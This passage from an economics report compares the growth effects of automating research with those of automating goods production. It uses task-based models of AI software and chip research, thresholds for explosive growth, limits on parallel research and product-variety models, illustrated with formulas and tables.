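The formula holds only if the work machines do grows faster than research input from people. In the example, that input grows by 3 percent a year, counting the effect of concentrating on fewer tasks. If machines never improve and their number grows only as fast as output, their work grows by about 2 percent a year. Machines then become the bottleneck, and technology growth ends up at 0.47 percent a year, the same rate as with fully automated research. Technology growth of 1 percent therefore requires machines that also improve by more than 1 percent a year. Aghion and colleagues note that machine work does grow fast enough when β is below 1, but most estimates of β for the whole economy are higher.

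Aghion and colleagues simply assume a pace of automation. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of AI research, the pace depends on progress itself. When technology improves by 1 percent, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ percent. Putting this into the growth formula gives

growth of technology = r·n / (1 − r·μ/(1 − σ))

This has the same form as the Cobb-Douglas result, with μ/(1 − σ) in place of f_R. With σ at 0.5, r at 0.32 and μ at 0.5, technology growth rises from 0.32 to 0.47 percent. If μ were above about 1.6, growth would explode even though the tasks are complements, provided that machines kept up. So a low σ doesn't rule out explosive growth when technology itself causes more automation. Davidson and colleagues also argue that fast enough automation overcomes bottlenecks. But the model leaves out the need for computing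 to run experiments, and nobody knows how large μ is.

### Seventy years of automation in American business

The history of goods production fits this picture. Using a short calculation, Jones and Tonetti find that at least 87 percent of productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened without new automation.

Output per worker, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year. Machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, which let people concentrate on fewer tasks. With σ at 0.3, this added 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 percent a year. That leaves about −0.1 percent a year for people getting better at their tasks and all other sources of progress. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year, so the 1.3-point difference must have come from better machines. Since about 35 percent of income went to machines, they must have improved roughly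 3.6 points a year faster than people.

If automation had stopped in 1950, when machines did about a third of the tasks, capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023 instead of reaching 42 percent. Productivity growth would have been about 1 percentage point a year lower, because fast progress in a vanishing part of the economy adds little to growth.

The calculation assumes that firms automated the tasks with the highest labour costs and that the frozen economy would have invented equally good machines. It also gives implausible results at a higher σ. With σ at 0.5, the lost growth is 134 percent of the total, because the accounting implies that people and everything else got worse by at least 0.9 percent a year. Either σ is lower than 0.5 or firms automated more slowly than ChatGPT estimated.

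The effect of halting new automation varies by industry. If farms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost at least 28 percent of their productivity growth. If other industries had stopped in 1987, the loss would have been 57 percent for motor vehicles, 50 percent for retail and for software, and only 20 percent for computer manufacturing, where nearly everything was improving quickly.

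### Automating goods and ideas together

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, with σ at 0.3, r at one third and population growth of 1 percent. In their model, laboratories buy all their inputs out of the economy's output, so goods and ideas require the same tasks and the automated share is always equal in the two sectors. The simulation is therefore useful for studying automation in both sectors together, but it can't show which sector's automation matters more.

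| | Machines improve as in US business since 1950 | Machines improve as in computer manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Machine progress minus human progress | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Initial growth of income per person | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |

In the slower scenario, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. In the faster one, income becomes infinite, though not until shortly before 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks.

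The numbers are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti lowered their figure for the gain by 2060 from 19 percent in their January draft to 13 percent in March. Slides that Charles Jones presented in May show slightly faster growth again in the slower scenario, and they label the peak in the faster scenario as 13 percent instead of 9.6 percent.

In one version of the slower scenario, people always have to do 3 percent of the tasks, such as calming a confused dementia patient at night. For about 75 years, growth still accelerates and income is indistinguishable from its path in the versions where machines eventually do everything. Growth slows only as automation approaches its limit, towards a rate based on the 0.5 percent a year by which people improve. Partial automation can therefore look, for several decades, like the start of a growth explosion.

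Automating a fixed fifth of research tasks has a smaller effect of the same kind. With λ at 1, β at 3.1, σ at 0.5 and plentiful machines, automating research at 1 percent a year for 22 years raises technology growth from 0.32 to 0.48 percent. Growth is still 0.40 percent fifty years after automation stops.

In the version between these extremes, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and the slower scenario leads to growth of 19 percent a year in the very long run. This figure is very sensitive to r. Long-run growth is Φ·n/(1 − Φ), where Φ measures the total strength of the feedback from ideas to output and back to ideas. Jones and Tonetti get a Φ of 0.95. Because Φ is proportional to r, an r only 6 percent higher would push Φ above one and make growth explosive, and Ekerdt and Wu's correction raises r by 85 percent.

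The near-term forecast depends more on how soon machines can do the remaining tasks. In the 2026 blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth*, Bayesian Investor accepts the model but expects general-purpose robots around the end of this decade and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. He or she notes that σ between human and machine tasks stops mattering once people are no longer the scarce input, which also holds in Jones and Tonetti's model. The early date for robots is much less certain than the point about σ, because it extrapolates from rapid progress on software benchmarks to physical work. Bayesian Investor also expects new bottlenecks after 2030, mostly in things like energy.

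## Which research is automated

So far this report has treated research as one activity with a single value of r. But r is about 5 for computer chips and 0.32 for the American economy as a whole, so it matters a great deal whether machines take over a fifth of the research on chips or a fifth of the research on crops, drugs and engines. In NBER working paper 35155, Davidson and colleagues therefore split research into three sectors (chips, AI software and everything else) and let AI take over tasks in each of them and in goods production.

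### Machines that improve as well as multiply

In the earlier formulas, laboratories bought their machines out of output, so research machines multiplied only as fast as the economy grew. AI can grow faster than that, because each chip does more work as technology improves. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, an earlier version of the working paper, define the work AI can do as

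AI labour = software quality × number of chips × quality of each chip

If a laboratory runs the same number of chips next year, but each chip does 30 percent more calculations per second and better software gets 50 percent more work out of each calculation, its AI labour rises by 95 percent.

Recent growth has been much faster than that. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. The computation needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. Multiplied together, the two trends give roughly a tenfold increase every year. But much of the first trend comes from companies spending more on chips, and that spending can't outgrow the economy forever. The second trend measures the computation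 needed to train a model, while AI labour depends on the computation needed to run it.

For the long run, write x for the growth rate of AI labour per person. The number of chips per person grows with output per person, so

x = g_S + g_H + g

where g_S and g_H are the growth rates of software and chip quality and g is the growth rate of output per person. If AI does a share f of the tasks in a research sector, that sector's research input grows at n + f·x, and its technology grows r times as fast. Call the research returns r_S for software, r_H for chips and r_A for other research. In goods production, AI adds f_Y·x to growth, on top of the g_A/(1 − α) that comes from general technology. Adding all this up and solving for x gives

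x = n × [r_S + r_H + r_A/(1 − α)] / (1 − D)

with D = f_Y + f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_A·r_A/(1 − α)

D is the further percentage of AI labour that a 1 percent increase in AI labour eventually brings about, by way of better technology and higher output. Growth explodes when D is above one. If λ is 1, each r is 1/β, and this is the condition in the working paper:

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/[(1 − α)β_A] > 1

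Without the two middle terms, it is the condition derived earlier for an economy with one research sector.

### What a share point is worth

The table uses an α of 0.4 and the values of β that Davidson and colleagues take from earlier studies of research effort and progress.

| Sector | β | Weight of a share point in D | Share that makes growth explosive if AI does nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
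| Goods production | none | 1 | All of it |
| AI software research | 1 | 1 | All of it |
| Chip research | 0.2 | 5 | 20% |
| Other research | 3.1 | 0.54 | Not even all of it |

The weights add up to 7.54, so if AI automates the same share of every sector, growth becomes explosive once that share passes 13 percent. In the one-sector version, the threshold was 65 percent. Chip research accounts for two thirds of the total weight. If AI automates only software and chip research, the threshold is 17 percent.

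Automating all of software research alone brings D to exactly one, which is the threshold. The 2025 version lists an r of 0.825 for a chess program and about 1.3 for other software, and the two values lead to opposite conclusions.

According to the column, automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much towards an explosion as automating one in goods production. The values above give a ratio of five. Ten is close to the ratio between chip research and other research.

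These weights measure how close the economy is to an explosion. They are a poor guide to what automation does to growth short of one. Output per person grows at

g = r_A·n/(1 − α) + [f_Y + f_A·r_A/(1 − α)] × x

The shares for software and chips appear only inside x. If AI did only chip research, chips would improve faster but output would grow exactly as before, because nobody would be using AI to make goods or do other research. Automating chip research speeds up growth by improving AI already used elsewhere in the economy. The next table starts with a tenth of goods tasks automated and adds another tenth in one sector at a time, with population growing by 1 percent a year.

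| Tasks that AI does | Long-run growth of output per person |
|---|---|
| None | 0.54% |
| 10% of goods | 1.26% |
| 10% of goods and 10% of software research | 1.35% |
| 10% of goods and 10% of other research | 1.73% |
| 10% of goods and 10% of chip research | 2.17% |
| 20% of goods | 2.17% |
| 10% of all four | 4.62% |

At these shares, automating a second tenth of goods production raises growth as much as automating a first tenth of chip research, even though chip research has five times the weight in D. Chip research matters more at higher shares. With a tenth of goods production automated, growth explodes once AI does 18 percent of chip research, whereas reaching that point by automating more goods production would require AI to do every task in it.

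Goods automation also raises growth far more here than it does with ordinary machines. Automating a fifth of goods tasks raised growth from 0.54 to 0.67 percent in the one-sector model, but here it raises growth to 2.17 percent. Human researchers keep improving chips and software, so AI gets better every year at the tasks it has taken over. The comparison between goods and research therefore depends on the research on AI that people still do, which neither f_Y nor f_R measures.

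Each additional percentage point of automation also raises growth by more than the last. With the same share automated in all four sectors, output per person grows 1.34 percent at a share of 5 percent, 4.62 percent at 10 percent and about 13 percent at 12 percent. Davidson and colleagues say automating 8 percent of tasks doubles the growth of output. In the equations above, growth of total output, which includes population growth, doubles at a share of about 7 percent.

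Davidson and colleagues' six-year simulation automates all software research and 5 percent of everything else, so D is 1 + 0.05 × 6.54, or 1.33. Automating that 5 percent lowers the r that software research needs for an explosion from 1 to about 0.67, and even the chess estimate of r is higher than that. The simulation leaves out bottlenecks, and Davidson and colleagues say an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to reach the singularity.

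### How firm is 13 percent?

The low threshold depends mostly on the value of r for chips. In *Discussion of "Is automating AI research enough for a growth explosion?"*, a set of comments from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, Luk (2025) points out that lowering r from 5 to 2 would raise the threshold from 13 to about 22 percent. Luk also asks whether r will stay stable.

An r of 5 is probably too high for AI because it credits researchers with the contribution of their laboratories and equipment. In a rough research note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) assume that thinking makes up 60 percent of the inputs, which lowers r to about 3. That change alone would put the threshold at 18 percent. They then double r to about 6, because better chips also let companies train more capable models, and reduce it to about 4 because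 researchers have already found the easier improvements. They would lower it further for the physical limits that chip experts expect, but still think it is comfortably above 1. The doubling and the later cuts are judgements, and only the first step relies much on data.

The condition's bigger assumption is that returns, r, stay constant, although no technology can improve forever. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect r to fall below 1 as chips approach a physical limit, which would make any period of accelerating growth part of an S-shaped curve. If chips stopped improving, their term would disappear from D and the threshold would rise to 39 percent. If software stopped improving too, the threshold would return to 65 percent.

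The same note gives rough odds that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself if people don't slow it down: 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. Chip production, the loop these researchers are most confident about, is part of the goods sector, but their estimate assumes that machines do all the work in it, with robots building chip factories and more robots.

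Luk also considers demand. Some services, such as companionship and care, may always need people. If customers keep wanting those services as everything else gets cheaper, they will spend a growing share of their income on them. This is also complementarity, but between products.

### When tasks are complements

All four weights assume that σ is one. Davidson and colleagues say openly that this rules out bottlenecks, and that they consider bottlenecks important.

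When σ is below one, the weights shrink as AI labour increases. Suppose AI does 13 percent of tasks and σ is 0.5. At first, when AI does as much of each of its tasks as people do of theirs, 1 percent more AI labour raises output by 0.13 percent. Once AI does a hundred times as much of each task, 1 percent more raises output by only 0.0015 percent. D falls towards zero, so with a fixed share there is no threshold short of full automation.

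Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. In the example, the weight would stay at 0.13 if AI's share of tasks had risen to about 94 percent by the time it did a hundred times as much of each task.

The pace of automation needed to sustain growth depends on the sector. With plentiful computing and a constant number of researchers, the earlier formula for continued automation reduces to technology growth of r·q/(1 − σ), where q is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that AI takes over each year. With σ at 0.5, keeping general technology growing at 1 percent a year requires AI to take over about 1.6 percent of the remaining research tasks each year. Keeping chips improving at their historical 35 percent a year requires only 3.5 percent. Research on chips is therefore still the most rewarding kind to automate when tasks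 are complements. These rates only sustain steady growth, and growth accelerates only if q keeps rising.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, separates two kinds of progress that are usually both called "better software". Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on tasks AI can already do. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do. The model covers only AI research, holds the number of chips and researchers fixed, and is used to test whether software progress could sustain its own acceleration. It treats tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61.

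AI has to become both cheaper and more capable fast enough, and faster progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other. If AI only gets cheaper, the tasks that people still do limit total research. For example, automating a fifth of AI research tasks once and then stopping could raise research input by at most a factor of 1.77, however cheap AI became. If AI only becomes more capable, the laboratory spreads the same computing power over more tasks, and total research can never exceed what its people and chips could do together.

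Each condition compares two growth rates that people can observe:

efficiency growth / growth of research effort > 1

shrinkage of the human-only share / [(1 − σ) × growth of research effort] > 1

Tadepalli estimates that research effort, measured by staff at leading AI companies, grew by 0.86 log points a year, or about 2.4-fold. Efficiency grew by 0.92 log points a year, or 2.5-fold. The ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth is therefore 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

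The second ratio was harder to estimate, because no public list shows which research tasks AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories and rated how far it has automated each one, but has published only totals. Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half of the time, and it has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combines this trend with data on how long METR's tasks take people, and estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining work. Just under half of the trend comes from better software. On these numbers, the second ratio is 3.45, and software progress alone shrinks the human-only share by about 69 percent a year, compared with the 28 percent that the condition requires.

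Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as a forecast. Estimates of efficiency growth range from about 9 percent to more than threefold a year. The capability estimate also makes the strong assumption that METR's 96 software and research tasks resemble the work of an AI laboratory. Most importantly, the model leaves out computing for experiments.

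The paper's main contribution to the comparison with goods production is to show that greater efficiency must take the place of saving when a software laboratory has a fixed stock of chips. A factory that automates more tasks can buy more machines out of the economy's growing output, but the laboratory cannot add chips. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, the laboratory can also buy more and better chips, which is why a modest amount of automation elsewhere helps software research reach the threshold.

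### How long one round takes

Davidson and colleagues treat feedback as continuous, so in their equations better chips start adding to AI labour as soon as researchers design them. Ord (2026) objects in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that real feedback comes in rounds that take time, and shows that whether a singularity is possible depends on how long each round takes.

Ord's illustration comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AI did all the research needed to keep computers getting faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. If no doubling can take less than six months, because factories need that long to produce a new chip, speed doubles twice a year from the third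 doubling on and never becomes infinite.

In general, a singularity requires the time per round to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. The size of the improvement in each round hardly matters. If rounds have a minimum length, growth may still accelerate, but it stays finite at every date even if each round brings an enormous improvement.

The minimum time for a round of research varies widely by the kind of research. Ord estimates decades for developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines, months for a better way of training a large model, and seconds for an improvement to the program that surrounds a model. The weights in D do not reflect these differences. Chip research has by far the largest weight and includes the slowest rounds, so the 13 percent threshold probably makes an explosion look closer than it is.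 The quickest rounds improve only a small part of what makes AI useful for research, and Ord expects them to stop producing gains early.

Measurements of r over a limited period can't establish whether growth will explode, because that depends on returns at levels of technology nobody has reached. Rising growth rates can't establish it either, since growth could be 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the one after, and continue in that pattern forever without a singularity. Ord also notes that Davidson and colleagues model AI getting cheaper to run but not more intelligent. This makes their result something of a lower bound, which works in the opposite direction to the point about slow rounds.

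Ord thinks progress could plausibly go through four phases. It first moves at the pace set by human researchers, then accelerates as AI shortens each round. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, it holds steady at a much faster rate, and it finally levels off as the technology approaches its limits. Acceleration could matter without being explosive, since AI research running ten times as fast would deliver a decade of progress every year. But if chips and software level off, AI becomes ordinary capital again, and growth falls back to the rates of the one-sector model, though from a much higher level of output.

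## Growth models in which more research input does not raise growth

In the idea equation, doubling research input multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, whether the economy starts with a thousand researchers or a trillion, so the pace has no upper limit. Ord's minimum time per round is one reason to doubt this, and growth theorists have others. In some of their models, automating a fifth of research adds very little to growth, and in one it can end growth altogether.

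### A ceiling on parallel work

A firm can double its output by doubling its workers, machines and land and doing the same thing twice, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one result between them. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that extra research input therefore speeds up progress only as far as people can split the work into different useful pieces, do them at the same time and combine the results.

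A λ below one allows for some overlap between researchers' work. But with λ at 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers still make progress ten times as fast, and a million times as many make it a thousand times as fast. Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory whose engineers are trying to raise its productivity. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before the next one can build on it.

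Trammell therefore replaces research input R in the idea equation with

effective research input = the smaller of R and P

P is the amount of research effort that today's tools and organisation can put to use at once. An accurate simulator of the production line raises P because engineers can then test many changes at the same time. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents also raises P.

After full automation, growth depends on how fast P rises. Suppose that every 1 percent improvement in technology raises P by p percent. Once P is smaller than R,

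growth rate of A = constant × A^(λp − β)

Growth is steady if p equals β/λ, which is 1/r. With r at 0.32, steady growth requires P to rise by 3.1 percent for every 1 percent gain in technology. If P rises faster, growth accelerates, but more slowly than in the standard model as long as P lags behind R. If P rises more slowly, growth fades. An r above one is therefore necessary, but no longer sufficient, for software research to explode on a fixed stock of chips.

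Nobody has measured p. Trammell thinks research input has usually been scarcer than P, which is why the standard model fits history reasonably well. AI could change that, since the number of AI researchers can grow much faster than any human workforce. Some experiments consist of computations that must wait for earlier ones, however many AI researchers there are. But AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, so Trammell thinks P could make a large one-time jump when machines take over.

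Trammell proposes giving the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to larger and larger groups of AI agents and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. In a small trial reported in *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories working in parallel reached the same levels of accuracy sooner than a single one, but they duplicated some work and spent $280 instead of $92. This is consistent with a λ below one, but three laboratories are far too few to show whether a maximum exists.

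If a fifth of research is automated, research input would reach the ceiling after roughly 650 years. This assumes that r is one third, σ is one, population grows by 1 percent a year, and P is now twice R and grows by 1 percent a year. Automation would raise research input by 25 percent at once, and input would then grow by 1.07 percent a year. At the ceiling, technology would be 26 percent above its old path and would return to its old growth rate, so automation would permanently raise the level of technology but not its growth rate. An AI workforce that grew tenfold a year would reach the same ceiling in under four months.

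The ceiling doesn't change the conditions under which goods automation has a growth effect or a level effect, but it can change which kind of automation raises growth more. At a high r, research automation has the larger growth effect in the standard model. It loses that lead once P becomes the limit, unless automation also makes P grow faster.

### Research spread over more products

Another family of models explains, without assuming that ideas get harder to find, why growth stayed at about 2 percent while the number of researchers rose so much. Alwyn Young published the first in 1998, and Pietro Peretto and Peter Howitt developed others. In these models, as Trammell describes in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a fixed number of researchers can improve a product by a constant percentage every year, forever. When the population grows, entrepreneurs introduce more products,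 because each entrepreneur needs a small monopoly to recover the cost of inventing something. Twice as many researchers then work on twice as many products, and each product improves as fast as before.

A larger population still makes people richer, since they value variety, but a one-time increase in population does not raise the long-run growth rate. Steady population growth adds a constant amount to that rate.

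In such a model, the effect of automating research depends on how the number of products responds. If products multiply in line with research input, the 25 percent increase in input from automating a fifth of research leads to 25 percent more products. If 1 percent more products raises income by 0.2 percent, income rises once, by 4.6 percent. If machines also accumulate, the number of products keeps growing slightly faster, and long-run growth rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.2 × 0.2), or 1.04. Goods automation has the same effect as before, so it raises growth more than research automation does whenever it affects growth at all.

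If the number of products follows the population instead, all the extra research goes into existing products. Each product then improves 25 percent faster permanently, and growth keeps speeding up as machines accumulate, because nothing in the model makes improvement harder. In this case, research automation has a far larger effect than goods automation.

Trammell noticed that the same property gives almost all of these models an absurd implication. Suppose 100 products each improve by 2 percent a year, and the economy stops making half of them. With the same value of variety, income falls by 13 percent. But each remaining product now has twice as many researchers and improves by 4 percent a year, so income catches up with its old path in seven years and then stays above it. Dropping seven eighths of the products lowers income by 34 percent, and income catches up in three years. If the range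 of products can shrink towards zero, output becomes infinite in an arbitrarily short time.

Real economies cannot move researchers instantly or have a fraction of a product, but a less extreme version of the policy would still be extremely valuable in these models, and any country, or even a large firm, could have tried it. The working paper *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) puts the gain from permanently cutting product variety to early modern levels at the equivalent of a hundredfold rise in income. This is a strong reason to doubt that the spread of research over more products mainly explains steady growth.

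Young's original model avoids the problem because research on a single product has severely diminishing returns. The product's rate of improvement rises with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of researchers, so raising research from 100 to 10,000 times the minimum needed speeds up improvement by only 45 percent. The working paper calls such severe diminishing returns empirically questionable.

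Evidence that individual products get harder to improve does not show that progress per researcher must fall across the whole economy. Bloom and colleagues found that research on single crops and chips had to grow to keep progress steady, which seems to contradict a constant rate of improvement per researcher. But in a model by Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), the economy grows at a constant rate even though each product gets harder to improve. Every firm eventually runs out of improvements and closes, and new firms replace it with technologies that have more room to improve. Trammell guesses that ideas getting harder to find explains most of the long fall in progress per researcher, but does not want to dismiss the opposing view, which many growth theorists hold.

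Trammell argues that if research on each product has severely diminishing returns, there may be a maximum rate at which anyone can improve a product. Fully automating the economy would then still accelerate growth, because robots would build more robots and the robots would improve, but growth would never become infinite. In the earlier example of a fully automated economy, growth starts at 15 percent a year. If technology can improve by at most 2 percent a year, growth reaches 35 percent after 35 years. Most of that growth comes from automating goods production.

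The other possibility is that the models are right and the world has wasted most of its research on trivially different products. Automated researchers that coordinated well could then make growth extremely fast by concentrating on a few products, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago and could not build anything. Automating research would matter far more than automating goods production. Trammell finds this possibility much less plausible, and it is hard to see why no firm would have found even a small part of such a gain.

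### When faster invention discourages inventors

In an appendix to their chapter, Aghion and colleagues present a model in which automating one part of research can stop growth. Innovation in the model takes two steps. First, a new general technology appears, such as electricity or the computer. Then human researchers have to invent a product that uses it. AI speeds up only the first step.

Whoever invents the product has a monopoly until something better replaces it, and the expected profits have to compete with factory wages for people's time. If general technologies arrive faster, each product has a shorter life and the expected profits fall. Some researchers take factory jobs, so the human step takes longer. Since every innovation needs both steps,

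growth = ln(size of each improvement) / (average wait for a new technology + average time to invent the product)

AI shortens the wait but can lengthen the invention time by more. The table gives an example in which each innovation raises productivity by 20 percent, the interest rate is 5 percent, factory output rises with the square root of the number of workers, and the whole workforce would need four years on average to invent the product. The old product stops earning as soon as a new general technology appears.

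| Average wait for a new technology | Workforce in research during the human step | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 75% | 1.2% |
| 6.7 years | 56% | 1.3% |
| 5 years | 31% | 1.0% |
| 4 years | 0% | 0% |

The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic, and the research shares are far higher than in any real economy. They illustrate a pattern in which a little automation helps but too much removes the reason to do the remaining research.

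The result depends entirely on the last assumption, that old products stop earning at once, which is not in the published equations. In those equations, the old product keeps earning until somebody invents its replacement. If AI cuts the wait to nothing, the time the human step takes still protects the inventor's profits, people keep doing research, and growth in the example rises towards 2.1 percent. Aghion and colleagues write that human research obviously falls to zero, but this does not follow from their equations. It would follow if customers stopped buying the old product as soon as they heard that something better was possible, which probably happens in some markets but not in most.

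They also qualify the result. If AI can do the second step too, growth no longer fades and can become explosive. And if speeding up the first step costs money, nobody will pay for it once human research has dwindled away, so the speedup would stop before it ended growth. But they add that very capable AI might make the first step almost free.

In the version where growth stops and the wait is four years, a subsidy that pays half of researchers' wages brings growth back to about 2 percent. The subsidy has to rise as technologies arrive faster. With a one-year wait, nobody does research unless the government pays more than 71 percent of wages.

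Longer protection is harder to design well. An ordinary patent wouldn't help here, because it stops copies but not better products. A guarantee of ten years' profits would more than double the value of an invention when the wait is four years. But if the law provided it by keeping the next product off the market, growth could never exceed 1.8 percent, because innovations would be at least ten years apart. If the successor paid a royalty instead, the payments would reduce its own profits when they were most valuable.

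Goods automation causes none of these problems. If machines let each worker produce 10 percent more, profits and factory wages rise in the same proportion, so the number of people who choose research stays the same. Output rises, but its growth rate does not. Research automation can have a larger effect, but in the version of the model where old products stop earning at once, it can also be worse than no automation.

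### Combining distant ideas

Competition affects the kind of research as well as the amount. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models innovations as combinations of existing ideas. For example, when the Hubble Space Telescope sent back blurred pictures, scientists sharpened them with existing algorithms, and their success led doctors to adopt the same algorithms for early screening. Combinations of ideas from such distant fields fail more often but are worth more when they succeed.

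Each attempt takes a fixed amount of research effort, and the elasticity of substitution between its tasks, σ, is one. AI costs a fifth as much as a researcher for the same work, so automating a fifth of the tasks makes an attempt 28 percent cheaper. New firms enter until expected profits just cover the cost. AI also makes every combination more likely to succeed, especially distant ones.

Automation encourages firms to combine more distant ideas. But competitors have the same AI, so every firm expects to lose its monopoly sooner. A distant success shortens the expected monopoly further, because it opens up new lines of research for rivals. If distant discoveries gave rivals no more to build on than close ones, automation would always push firms towards more distant combinations.

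In the model solved with the baseline values of Bazzichi and colleagues, automating the first fifth of research increases the chosen distance by about half, nearly doubles the number of research firms, and raises long-run growth from 0.3 to 0.5 percent a year. The distance starts to fall once AI does about 80 percent of the research tasks, but growth keeps rising because innovations come more often.

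With a second set of parameter values, distant discoveries open up more research for rivals, and extra firms interfere with each other less. The distance of discoveries then peaks when AI does about 25 percent of the tasks, and growth peaks when it does about 70 percent. Automating more than that lowers growth, but even with almost everything automated, growth is only about 7 percent below its peak.

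The growth effect is permanent because every success raises knowledge by a percentage that does not depend on how much people already know, which amounts to a β of zero. Distance has little to do with the permanence. With a β above zero, a cheaper attempt would have only a level effect. Bazzichi and colleagues also assume that the price of AI rises in step with wages, which removes the feedback from cheaper machines to more research. They chose the values to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them, so the size of the growth effect is weak evidence about real economies.

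The model does not automate goods production. If machines made its factory workers more productive, profits and the cost of research would rise together, so output would be higher but its long-run growth rate would not change. Automating the first fifth of research is therefore better in the long run than automating a fifth of goods production, but automating a further fifth of the remaining research tasks can be worse than stopping there if machines already do most research tasks.

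Bazzichi and colleagues find that firms choose combinations that are closer together than is best for society, unless a single discovery raises knowledge by more than about 170 percent, which is rare. They suggest that longer protection could encourage bolder research by making firms worry less about rivals who follow up a distant success. In the appendix by Aghion and colleagues, longer protection would instead serve to keep people in research at all.

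Evidence on whether AI narrows research is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of natural science papers that found scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by nearly 5 percent. They also cite work that found basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased after the protein program AlphaFold2 appeared. Neither study measures how long innovators keep their profits, which drives the result in the model.

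Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* without relying on competition. In their model, AI condenses existing knowledge and people combine the results into new ideas. This saves effort, but AI may filter out knowledge that would have proved valuable later. AI speeds up innovation when knowledge is very scarce or very abundant, but in between, faster progress in AI can slow innovation.

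## How long the research effect takes and how big each sector is

If research input rises once by a factor of m, the level of technology eventually rises by a factor of m^r, but most people alive at the time would see only part of the gain. The gains from automating goods production arrive much sooner. Goods production also uses about twenty times as much labour as research, so a fifth of its tasks covers far more labour than a fifth of research tasks.

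### The path after a boost

Write g for the old growth rate of technology and x for the level of technology relative to its old path, so that x starts at 1. The extra research multiplies the pace of progress by m^λ. Being ahead of the old path makes ideas harder to find, which divides the pace by x^β. Technology therefore grows at g × m^λ × x^(−β), and x grows at that rate minus g:

growth rate of x = g × (m^λ × x^(−β) − 1)

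The equation is easiest to solve for x^β, which closes a fraction β·g of its remaining distance to m^λ every year. After t years,

x = [1 + (m^λ − 1)(1 − e^(−β·g·t))]^(1/β)

At the start the bracket equals 1. Much later the exponential term vanishes and x reaches m^(λ/β), which is m^r.

Suppose software does a fifth of every researcher's work, so that m is 1.25. Suppose also that λ is 1 and that technology had been growing by 1 percent a year, roughly the recent American rate. The table shows how far technology is ahead of its old path.

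| Years after the boost | β = 3.1 (r = 0.32) | β = 1 (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 30 | 4.7% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 7.2% | 15.8% |
| Long run | 7.5% | 25% |

The rate at which ideas get harder to find, β, hardly affects the gain in technology over the first decade. Technology grows by 1.25 percent in the first year whatever β is, because researchers have not yet used up the easier ideas. β matters more as the gain accumulates, and after a century the gain with β at 1 is more than twice the gain with β at 3.1.

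The speed also depends on g. If the population grows by 1 percent a year and r is 0.32, technology grows by only 0.32 percent a year in the long run. The same boost then yields a gain of 0.8 percent after ten years instead of 2.1 percent, although the final gain is still 7.5 percent.

The smooth approach to the long-run path assumes that knowledge never goes out of date. If it does, the innovation cycles described by Le Van and colleagues can arise. An economy ahead of its long-run path discovers too little to replace obsolete knowledge, drops below the path, and then overshoots again as discoveries become easier.

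### The same boost in goods production

If the same software makes everyone who produces goods and services 25 percent more effective, output rises at once by a factor of 1.25^0.6, or about 14 percent, with α at 0.4. The gain grows to 25 percent as the economy builds more capital. If half of the remaining gap closes every eleven years, as in Lucas's US figures, output is about 19 percent higher after a decade.

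Better technology also attracts capital, so a 7.5 percent gain in technology eventually raises output by 12.7 percent. The next table compares output after the two boosts. The research columns overstate output because they assume that capital keeps up with technology immediately.

| Years after the boost | Goods production | Research, β = 3.1 | Research, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 0% | 0% |
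| 10 | 19% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| 30 | 23% | 7.9% | 11% |
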